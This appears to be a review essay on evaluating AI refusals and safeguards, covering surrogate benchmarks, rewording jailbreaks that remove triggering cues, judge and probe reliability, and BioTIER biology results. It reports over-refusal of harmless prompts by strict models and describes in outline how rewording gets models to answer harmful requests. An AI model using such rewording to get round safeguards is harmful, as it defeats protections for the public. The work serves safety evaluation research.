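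A model may fail a rewritten problem without objecting to it, because the rewriting spoiled the problem or the strange setting was confusing. To control for this, the researchers made UnicornMath, which replaces the sinister objects with harmless but equally unexpected ones, such as mythical creatures and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model being tested could solve the UnicornMath version. This precaution was sensible because the largest Llama model solved 95.1% of the original GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of UnicornMath, presumably before this filter.

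With known answers and a baseline, the researchers could calculate how much accuracy a model loses:

loss = (B − J) / B

Here B is the model's accuracy without the added restriction, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after someone has defeated the safeguard. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the model has lost a quarter of its accuracy. In the experiments, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often the safeguard failed. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack can therefore greatly overstate how much useful help the attacker got.

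Making the models refuse mathematics doesn't seem to have reduced their general ability. The smallest Llama model scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before the change and 84.1% to 84.6% after it. The lost accuracy therefore probably came from the method used to get around the safeguard, not from the safeguard itself.

EvilMath and UnicornMath contain the same harmless arithmetic, so when Haiku solves one version of a problem and refuses the other, it must be reacting to the vocabulary and setting. GPT-4o could keep changing the topic until Haiku refused, so the 92.8% figure doesn't measure how often Haiku refuses sums with alarming vocabulary. If each version had an independent 41% chance of being refused, five attempts would be enough to reach that figure, since 1 − 0.59^5 is about 0.93.

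Using these surrogates to predict real misuse assumes that a model behaves similarly whether the refusal someone gets past is artificial or real. This is plausible for the loss of accuracy, because rewriting a question can garble it whatever the subject. It is less plausible for the refusal rate, because a model told to refuse all biology only has to recognise the topic, whereas a real safeguard has to distinguish a dangerous question from a student's question on the same topic. EvilMath does use real safety training, but the refusals it collects are mistakes, because the answers to its maths problems are harmless.

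### Proxy questions rewritten until a model refuses

Brown and colleagues kept biology as the subject but tried to make the questions more dangerous. To study how providers could detect covert misuse, they wanted questions that weak models without safeguards would get wrong, safety-trained models would refuse, and strong models could answer if willing. If weak models could answer the questions, an attacker would gain little from using a stronger model.

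They started from WMDP questions and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to be more unsafe while staying on the same topic. They then put the results through a series of filters:

| Stage | Biology questions left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 | – |
| Three strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Safety-trained Claude models refuse | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models usually answer wrongly, and the researchers remove similar questions | 50 | 4% |

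The paper is inconsistent about the starting number. Its appendix describes three rounds of writing with 7,500 candidates in total, also narrowed to 50 questions. By either count, about 1% or fewer were kept.

The refusal filter matters most here. The Claude models refused about 30% of the answerable questions (1,227 of 4,042), and the researchers discarded the rest, which raised the refusal rate to 100% without any change in the safeguards. The 100% is therefore a result of the filter, not a measure of Claude's safety. The 30% doesn't measure safety either, because GPT-4.1 wrote the candidate questions and nobody established how many of them a model should refuse.

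Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose safeguards A and B each refuse 30% of a large pool of questions, and an evaluator keeps only the questions that A refused. A scores 100% on these. B scores 100% if it refused the same questions, 30% if its refusals are unrelated to A's, and zero if the two sets of refusals don't overlap. In the last two cases B would look weaker than A, although both refused equally often on the full pool.

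The final 50 questions show how much models can differ. Brown and colleagues asked each question directly and measured the share of correct answers. A model can't both refuse a question and answer it correctly, so its refusal rate could have been at most 100% minus that share.

| Model | Correct answers | Highest possible refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 97.0% |
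| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 35.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 22.3% |

GPT-5 was not used in the selection but still answered almost no questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to refusals. In contrast, o3-mini refused fewer than a quarter of the questions. The paper's text gives o3 a refusal rate above 90%, which is incompatible with its 31.3% correct answers.

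Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is also surprising because it was one of the models used for the filter, yet it refused at most 85% of the questions that survived. Perhaps a refusal from either Claude model was enough to keep a question. Chance could also explain part of the drop. For example, a safeguard might always refuse 400 of 1,000 prompts and refuse each of the other 600 half the time. On the first pass it would refuse about 700. If the evaluator kept those 700 and sent them again unchanged, the safeguard would refuse about 550 of them, or 79%. An evaluator who had reworded the prompts between passes might wrongly attribute the drop from 100% to 79% to the new wording.

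This effect will be small for a model that nearly always responds to the same prompt in the same way, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did in RefusalBench. But it can only lower the second score, so a test of rewording shouldn't start from prompts chosen because a model refused them once.

Brown and colleagues present the 50 questions as stand-ins for difficult, harmful requests that would give an attacker real help. There is some evidence that the questions are difficult. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on them closely tracked general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions). The evidence for harm is weaker, because a question counted as harmful if a Claude model refused it. If Claude refused some questions because of an alarming word, as Haiku did with arithmetic, those questions would also pass the filter. A rewriter told to make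 questions more unsafe may well add such words.

The correct answers are uncertain too, because the researchers accepted whatever the three strong models agreed on, and models can share a mistake. Claude answered nearly all the original WMDP questions but refused about 30% of the answerable rewrites. Because the rewriting changed both content and wording, nobody can say how much of the increase in refusals came from more dangerous content and how much from more dangerous-sounding language.

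### From a threat model to a prompt

Ackerman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, deriving their prompts from what an attacker would need to do. They object that sets like WMDP, which are long lists of separate questions, hide how the answers fit together. A model might get only 25% of the questions right, but those might cover everything needed for one important task. Similarly, a model with a high average refusal rate might still answer every question needed for such a task.

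The project covers only bacteria and has a five-level structure. Ten biosecurity experts divided the course of an attack into 9 broad categories and 27 elements, then identified 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that someone carrying out these tasks might ask, and the team cut these to 1,361. The lowest level is the prompt, the exact text that someone gives a model to get an answer to one of these questions.

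*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from a web-based writing exercise, red teaming and existing benchmarks. The team kept 1,010 of them after removing duplicates, low-quality items and prompts that could not reveal uplift, meaning help beyond what ordinary search tools provide.

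Like a template, one version of the finished set has a slot for the name of the bacterium, and another also has slots for places (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*). As in RefusalBench, an evaluator can change the name and keep the rest of the request fixed.

Many benchmarks replace notorious pathogens with milder ones for safety. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this can give misleading results about what a model knows. There may be less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common one, but more about its history as a weapon. A model's ability with the substitute could therefore be higher or lower than with the real agent. The effect on refusals is easier to guess. The name of a notorious pathogen is a triggering cue, so replacing it will probably lower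 the refusal rate, even if the rest of the request stays the same.

The team tested the set on an unnamed open model. Fifteen experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. Answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. On the stricter of two standards, 47.6% of answers were worrying if that meant either unsafe or both accurate and complete, but only 10.0% were if it meant unsafe, accurate and complete. Evaluators who use expert graders therefore still have to decide what counts as harmful help.

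The researchers altered the pilot's prompts to keep refusals low, because they wanted as many answers as possible for the experts to grade. The 8.1% refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary requests.

When the questions are used to test safeguards, the main assumption is that attackers ask what experts think they would ask. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody involved has planned a biological attack. Including people without technical training was a good way to imitate novices, though graduate students in terrorism studies may not phrase things as an actual extremist would. The team also reworded some questions to make them clearer or technically accurate. That probably made them better tests of knowledge, but it would have removed some of the mistakes and vagueness found in real novices' questions.

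Selecting prompts for uplift also changes which requests the evaluation represents. The team dropped questions that were easy to answer without AI, although a real attacker would presumably ask many of them. The remaining prompts represent requests for which a model's help would matter most. Those requests are sensible to study, but their refusal rate won't match the rate for everything an attacker types.

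Ackerman and colleagues consider low-skilled attackers more likely than capable groups to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model. They also point out that prompts that would help these attackers may be identical to those of harmless beginners. When the prompts are identical, the prompt alone can't show whether a refusal is correct.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, recommends matching tasks to the individual steps of a path towards harm, so that the results together can indicate whether a model could complete the whole path. If each of ten steps had a 90% success rate, the chance of completing all ten would be 35%, but only if the steps were independent and allowed no second attempts. Ackerman and colleagues found that the process has alternative routes and feedback loops, so multiplying the success rates could give a badly wrong estimate.

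*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, addresses the more basic problem that readers often can't tell what a surrogate is meant to represent. Its example text describes the attackers of concern as a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It then specifies which part of that threat a benchmark covers and notes that the benchmark leaves out pathogens that people have used as weapons. Such a statement gives critics specific claims to dispute, but it doesn't show that the surrogate is good.

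### Measuring how similar two tasks are

All these designs rely on someone's judgment that the stand-in task is close enough to the harmful one. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this judgment with a measurement. Their concern is uplift to human users, not refusals, but the problem of generalising from a safe task is the same.

In their scheme, experts give every task 18 ratings, for qualities such as complexity, the amount of biology, the tools required and the potential scale of harm. A formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers then check whether results on one task predict results on others within a chosen range of similarity. They should extend their conclusions to a more distant, dangerous task only if the predictions are good enough.

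The suggested standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² compares a prediction's errors with the errors from always guessing the average, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than that guess. "Out-of-sample" means the researchers test the prediction on data they didn't use to create it, which guards against finding a pattern that exists only in the original results.

An R² of 0.25 is a very low threshold for safety decisions. Using the surrogate multiplies the typical error by √(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.25 reduces it by only 13%. If refusal rates on real requests varied across systems with a standard deviation of 20 points, a surrogate that just met the threshold would still typically be off by about 17 points. The paper's appendix has an even weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by 3%.

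As printed, the similarity formula halves the score if all the weights are doubled, even though the tasks haven't changed. In a worked example from biosecurity, a harmless proxy and a task of concern have a similarity of 0.78, which a second formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the parameters for illustration, and with those parameters even a similarity of zero would give a 68% chance.

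In the example, the proxy and the real task have similar ratings on most qualities but very different ratings on those concerned with risk. The proxy gets 0.2 for potential scale, compared with 0.8 for the real task. A proxy can therefore get a high overall score even when it differs from the real task in the qualities that should determine whether a model refuses.

Checking a proxy against a dangerous task requires results from the dangerous task, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary. Testing whether results on some safe tasks predict results on others helps, but it can't show that the pattern holds for dangerous tasks, because safeguards are supposed to behave differently on those.

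The proposal may be easier to apply to refusals than to uplift, because nobody would have to attempt a dangerous task. An evaluator with authorised access could send both surrogate and real requests to a dozen systems, record which ones each system declined and discard any answers unread. The evaluator could then publish how well refusal rates on the surrogate requests predicted those on the real ones, without releasing any prompts. The 18 ratings would need additions, since none of them describes how a request is worded.

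## Does refusal survive a change of wording?

By 2024, researchers knew that a language model's test score depends partly on how the instructions are worded. In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) tested models on the same language-understanding questions with 8 to 18 different instructions per task, in English and Japanese. Scores varied enough that models couldn't be compared fairly using one wording, so the team proposed a metric, adapted from finance, that accounts for the variation.

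Tests on natural text also miss some weaknesses. MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, trained two classifiers to find reports of drug side effects in social media posts. The classifiers scored similarly on ordinary posts but differed on tests built from 99 handwritten templates, some of which denied a side effect. A sample of 1,000 real posts contained only one such denial, so ordinary posts would hardly have tested how the classifiers handle them.

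A safeguard may have good reason to react to the wording of a harmful request, because the wording can be evidence of what the person wants. The concern is that refusals also depend on wording when the aim of the request is the same.

### Removing the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter tested whether models still refuse reworded prompts, using their 207 deduplicated AdvBench prompts and HarmBench's 200 standard prompts. They reworded each prompt to remove its triggering cues while keeping its aim, and sent both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate rose from 3.86% for the original prompts to 87.54% for the reworded ones. On HarmBench, it rose from 10.55% to 79.10%.

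| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |
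| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |

A model's attack success rate on the original prompts was a poor predictor of its rate on the reworded ones. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two rates was about 0.2 for AdvBench and −0.1 for HarmBench, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rates on the original HarmBench prompts and the highest on the reworded ones.

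Golchin and Wetter developed their method on these two prompt sets, so they repeated the test on 288 StrongREJECT prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4 in place of the retired Sonnet 3.7. The mean rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. They didn't select the prompts for having been refused by a model, so selection doesn't explain the rise.

The models did little or no reasoning before they answered. Golchin and Wetter set reasoning to low for Gemini 3 Pro, turned it off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used a non-reasoning version of Grok 4, because they thought the task didn't need reasoning. But they also cite work that uses reasoning to make models more robust, so the same models might refuse more often if they reasoned more. The experiment didn't include newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

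### How much could the judge explain?

Changing only the judge can move a score by as much as the rewording did. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks (attempts to get around a safeguard) on three open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One jailbreak's success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the responses, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether they were specific and convincing. One model merely restated the request in 31 of 50 responses.

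The number of attempts also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2, the strictest judge found no successes. When they collected 100 responses to each request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests.

Golchin and Wetter's comparison avoids both problems. Each prompt in the table got one response, and GPT-5.1 graded them all. To count as a success, a response to a reworded prompt had to score in the top three of five grades for both harm and practicality, meaning how well its details would carry over to the real world. A response to an original prompt only had to meet the harm threshold. The stricter standard for reworded prompts should have lowered their success rate, so it can't explain the rise.

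Three human experts also graded 100 of the responses. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on harm for 90% of these responses and on practicality for 94%, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 82% and 77%. Most responses in the sample fell into one class, which makes the 90% less impressive. If 88 of the 100 were harmful, a judge that called everything harmful would agree with the experts 88% of the time.

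Even so, judging errors are unlikely to explain the result. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for agreement on harm is 83%. If agreement were that low and every error were a false alarm, 17 of every 100 responses would be wrongly flagged as harmful, and the true rate of harmful responses to reworded AdvBench prompts would be about 71%. If the error rate were twice as high because the judge was worse on reworded prompts than on the whole sample, the true rate would still be about 54%.

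A more serious concern is that GPT-5.1 also wrote the reworded prompts. A model may too readily grade its own rewrite as keeping the original aim, and the only check on this is the 100 responses that people graded. Regrading all the responses with an unrelated model would be an inexpensive way to add another.

### Did the reworded prompts ask for the same thing?

The rewriting changed the setting of the requests as well as their vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter conclude that triggering cues largely drive refusals, but their experiment can't separate the effect of removing the cues from the effect of changing the setting. Separating them would take two more versions of each prompt, one that keeps the cues in the new setting and one that removes them from the old setting. Harmless requests rewritten in the same way would also show whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless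 ones.

The practicality grade was supposed to catch answers that no longer applied to the real world, but on average 99.3% of the harmful answers to reworded AdvBench prompts passed it, as did 98.1% of those to reworded HarmBench prompts. Perhaps nearly all the answers were practical, or perhaps the test was too easy to pass. The grade allowed for "reasonable adjustments" by the user, and nobody measured how much work those adjustments would take.

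The paper describes two of the answers in detail, one about disinformation and one about a network for stolen cars, and matches each part to tactics that criminals or propagandists use. This is good evidence that the answers still concerned the original harm, but not that they would help anyone much, since a newspaper investigation might describe the same tactics. A better test would compare each answer with what the same model would say to the original request if it had no safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues made that kind of comparison with harmless questions and found that some methods of getting around refusals made the model lose most of its accuracy.

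The loss may also depend on the subject. General advice can do harm by itself in much of what AdvBench covers, such as scams and propaganda. Technical work in biology depends more on exact details, which are probably harder to preserve when the setting changes. The 87.54% figure is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a biology safeguard would perform.

### Would anyone write them that way?

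A language model reworded the prompts to avoid words that trigger safeguards, so the reworded prompts aren't a sample of how people write. Golchin and Wetter also present their method as a jailbreak. The results best represent a user who disguises requests deliberately and well. A user who is merely vague, or who doesn't think of the request as dangerous, would word it differently, and the refusal rate for such users could be much higher.

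All the rewrites also came from one model, which probably has a recognizable style. Golchin and Wetter counted near-copies among the original prompts but not among the rewrites. If the rewrites share a style, they amount to fewer than 207 independent prompts, just as prompts made from a single template would.

Both authors work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and could profit from the conclusion that public safety datasets are inadequate. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a replication, and the paper publishes the prompts and settings needed for one. But it doesn't justify dismissing an effect of about 70 to 85 points on three prompt sets.

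The experiment shows that a model can refuse nearly every prompt in a public set and still give harmful answers when the same aims appear in another form. It does not show how much refusal rates would drop for requests that people write naturally.

### Filters that faced new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested filters on 145 new prompts that its author wrote, many of them set in plausible professional contexts. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

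Comparing accuracy in this way exaggerates some of the drops. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that blocked nothing would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The paper's other figures make it possible to estimate results for the harmful prompts alone:

| Filter | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts not cleared |
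|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | about 90% | 29–36% | 9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | about 22% | 19–27% | 3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | about 50% | 46–53% | 34% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real. Meta's LlamaGuard had a reported gap of 26 points but was about equally weak on both sets. Granite-Guardian was stable, but it caught only half the harmful prompts and failed to clear a third of the harmless ones.

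The study also tested seven formats for a filter's instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which the paper interprets as a sign that the filter understands meaning. But Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts, so a filter that is stable under one kind of rewording may not be stable under another.

LlamaGuard did much better in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which reports that it caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts. It caught only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which probably explains its low score in the other study, where most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreaks. LlamaGuard's success on plain requests may not count as transfer, because those prompts were public and its developers could have trained on similar ones.

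Fomin's results also help explain why one detector in *GuardNet* scored zero on a newer prompt set. The same detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in Fomin's test, though some came from AdvBench, which dates from 2023. Its developers trained it to find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in text that a model reads. It probably failed in *GuardNet* because it was trained for a different task, rather than because the prompts were new.

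### Probes that faced new sources

A stricter test of unfamiliar wording is to leave an entire source of prompts out of training. Fomin gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained a probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this for each dataset. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. Across four models, AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

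Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But when Fomin removed the features that looked like such shortcuts, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, so these shortcuts may not cause the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ran a similar test with 13 datasets. They also tried adding an instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and then read the probe at that point. Together with the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, this gives several results for probes on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, none of which had trained on the dataset used to test it:

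| Probe | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful training set (Wang and colleagues) | 15–42% | 8–29% | 6–14% |
| 16 other datasets (Fomin) | 91% | 43% | 7% |
| 12 other datasets (David and Fomin) | 78% | 24% | 1% |
| 12 other datasets, with added instruction (David and Fomin) | 94% | 45% | 1% |

More varied training data seems to help a great deal. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions used by both Wang and colleagues and Fomin, the narrowly trained probes had false-positive rates of 6% to 14%, while the broadly trained probe had a rate of 0.4%. The probes also differed in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole gap. Every probe did better on AdvBench than on HarmBench, which is expected if AdvBench's wording is more stereotyped. An evaluator who tested only on AdvBench could conclude that the last probe transfers almost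 perfectly, though it missed more than half of HarmBench.

A probe can also have a high AUC and still miss most harmful prompts. On Google's Gemma model, David and Fomin's probe had an AUC of 0.98 for AdvBench without the added instruction. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 21% of the harmful ones. Adding the instruction raised this to 84%, but on Alibaba's Qwen model the average gain across datasets was under 5 points.

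### Where performance held up

Some detectors transferred well. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes entirely on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, five of which contained natural text. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task. They may have transferred because the training conversations varied in tone, length, language and style, and because the team removed examples that could be classified from single words.

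However, the probes screened for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, rather than for harmful requests as such. The team also made the test easier by dropping ambiguous cases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes for cyber misuse on data that always differed from the training data. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones until the team changed the probes' design, and broad transfer also required more diverse training data. The best probes performed about as well as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the techniques did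 not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, improved their probes by changing only the training data. A detector that used only text lengths and positions in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. Ordinary probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an attack. After the researchers added such texts to the training data, labelled as harmless, the rate fell to between 3% and 16% in the applications used in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied with the model and the threshold.

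A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the evaluator uses. Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of the Dolly instructions but 17.4% of ordinary business emails from the Enron archive. For biology, the relevant harmless prompts are scientists' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set a probe and a separate filter model to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. At those settings, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the filter model did.

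## Do safeguards refuse hazardous questions written by biologists?

A language model wrote the reworded prompts in Golchin and Wetter's experiment, and the prompts covered all kinds of harm. Having biologists write the questions tests realistic wording in biology more directly. SecureBio did this for BioTIER, whose 542 prompts come from 15 specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields.

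### How BioTIER varies its wording

Marshall and colleagues started from topics rather than sentence patterns. They divided three tiers of risk into themes, and the specialists wrote prompts for each theme by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and was included only if the reviewers reached consensus.

| Tier | Prompts | Themes | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
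| Catastrophic risks | 249 | 17 | Refuse general users and ordinary researchers |
| Biomedical research that others could exploit | 149 | 12 | Refuse general users, answer verified researchers |
| Related ordinary biology | 144 | 24 | Answer everyone |

A product for the general public should therefore refuse 398 prompts and answer 144.

The specialists deliberately varied the form of the prompts. Some are open requests, and others place the question inside a research scenario. They range from one sentence to several paragraphs, and the tone may be academic, casual, curious or urgent. Some name no organism, so a safeguard can't recognise them from a list of pathogens. Language models rated each prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill it implied, and the specialists wrote more prompts where they found gaps.

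This is much closer to how people write than a filled template, though Marshall and colleagues report no comparison with real requests. The review process may also have excluded questions that look innocent by themselves, because reviewers who see only a prompt can agree that it is hazardous only if the hazard is visible in the text. The designers also decided how many prompts each theme received, from 5 to 32 in the two hazardous tiers, so a refusal rate of 90% is the share of their list that was refused, regardless of which questions attackers ask most.

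The prompts that models should answer are also generally shorter, less creative and more conceptual than the ones they should refuse. Wang and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless prompts largely by sentence form, and a filter could probably gain some points on BioTIER in the same way.

Each model received each prompt ten times, as a single message without tools and usually at its highest reasoning setting. A block by the provider counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether the response contained the specific information requested. A partial answer surrounded by warnings counted as an answer, and general information offered in place of the specific information counted as a refusal. All three judges agreed on about 96% of the responses they graded.

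Marshall and colleagues report "compliance" rates, meaning compliance with the benchmark's policy. A model with 90% compliance on hazardous prompts therefore refused 90% of them, whereas in research on refusals "compliance" usually means answering the prompt. The figures below are given as refusal and answer rates instead. They don't measure the quality of the answers, because the judges did not check accuracy and a useless answer counts the same as a helpful one.

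### What 52 models did

The 52 models came from ten developers, and SecureBio first tested them between April and June 2026. Their refusal rates on the hazardous prompts cover almost the whole possible range:

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1% |
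| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% |

Several Claude models at the top of the table refused more than nine in ten questions that specialists had worded in many different ways, so natural wording doesn't defeat every safeguard. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than half. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra biological protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. If they are right, Anthropic's dedicated biology safeguards transferred well to these questions, but its general safety training did not.

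Results for older models from other developers show more clearly how badly a public prompt set can predict responses to biologists' hazardous questions. In Golchin and Wetter's test, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a harmful answer to any of the 207 original AdvBench prompts. But on BioTIER, the GPT-4 series refused only about 11% to 26% of the hazardous prompts, and the Gemini 2.5 series about 9% to 12%. Wording can't explain the whole gap, because AdvBench mostly covers other kinds of harm and a developer may never have trained the model to refuse specialised biology questions.

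Ten of the 398 hazardous prompts drew a refusal from every model, counting a model as refusing if it declined in at least seven of ten runs. The count falls to 4 if a model must decline in all ten. Both figures mostly reflect the models that refuse least. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the prompts, so at most 19 could have drawn a refusal from every model. Seven of the 10 concern a pathogen or toxin on official control lists, compared with 174 of the 398 (44%). This is consistent with notorious names triggering refusals, but 10 prompts are too few to establish it, since a random draw of 10 would include 7 or more such prompts about 9% of the time.

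### The theme that the best models missed

The four models with the highest refusal rates, all Claude models, shared a weakness on one theme of 12 prompts. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that each model answered. Marshall and colleagues leave the theme unnamed for safety.

| Model | Answered in this theme | Answered in all other hazardous themes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 386 (2.1%) |
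| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 386 (2.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 386 (3.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 14 of 386 (3.6%) |

None of the 52 models refused more than half of the theme's 12 prompts, and 36 answered all of them. This is unsurprising for a permissive model, but GPT-5.4 also answered all 12, despite answering only about 31% of the hazardous prompts overall. If the topic made no difference, GPT-5.4 would answer all 12 by chance less than once in a million times.

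The safeguards more likely failed because they don't cover the topic than because of how the prompts were worded. BioTIER's prompts vary in phrasing, and a safeguard that depended on triggering cues should have caught at least a few of the 12. The developers may have overlooked the topic, or they may have decided that the information is acceptable. In the second case, they disagree with SecureBio about policy, and training on new phrasings would not resolve the disagreement.

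The evidence for a content gap is indirect. Some topics lend themselves to calm, academic questions, so all 12 prompts may lack alarming language despite the general effort to vary it. An evaluator with access could check by rewriting the 12 prompts in blunter language without changing what they ask for. If the models then refused, the safeguards would already cover the topic but miss calmly worded questions about it. If they still answered, the gap would be in the content.

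Marshall and colleagues looked for patterns in which prompts different models refuse. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table of results. The main pattern, with 61% of the variation, was how often a model refuses overall. The second, with 10%, separated models that also refuse conceptual questions, notably Anthropic's, from those that mainly refuse practical ones. This second pattern correlated with how practical a prompt was (0.36) but hardly at all with its length (0.01), so length seems to matter little to how models differ once overall caution is set aside. The analysis did not include directness or tone, the qualities most relevant to a wording gap.

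### What the strictest models refuse by mistake

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the Claude models that refused hazardous prompts most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while Anthropic's other strict models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

Counting refusals of harmless prompts as errors, along with answers to hazardous ones, changes the ranking. Youden's index, which weighs the two errors equally, is 81 to 84 points for Opus 4.8, about 73 for Sonnet 4.6 and 71 to 73 for GPT-5. GPT-5 refused far fewer hazardous prompts than Sonnet 4.6, but almost no harmless ones. A developer who worries more about a catastrophe than about refusing students' harmless questions could reasonably prefer Sonnet 4.6.

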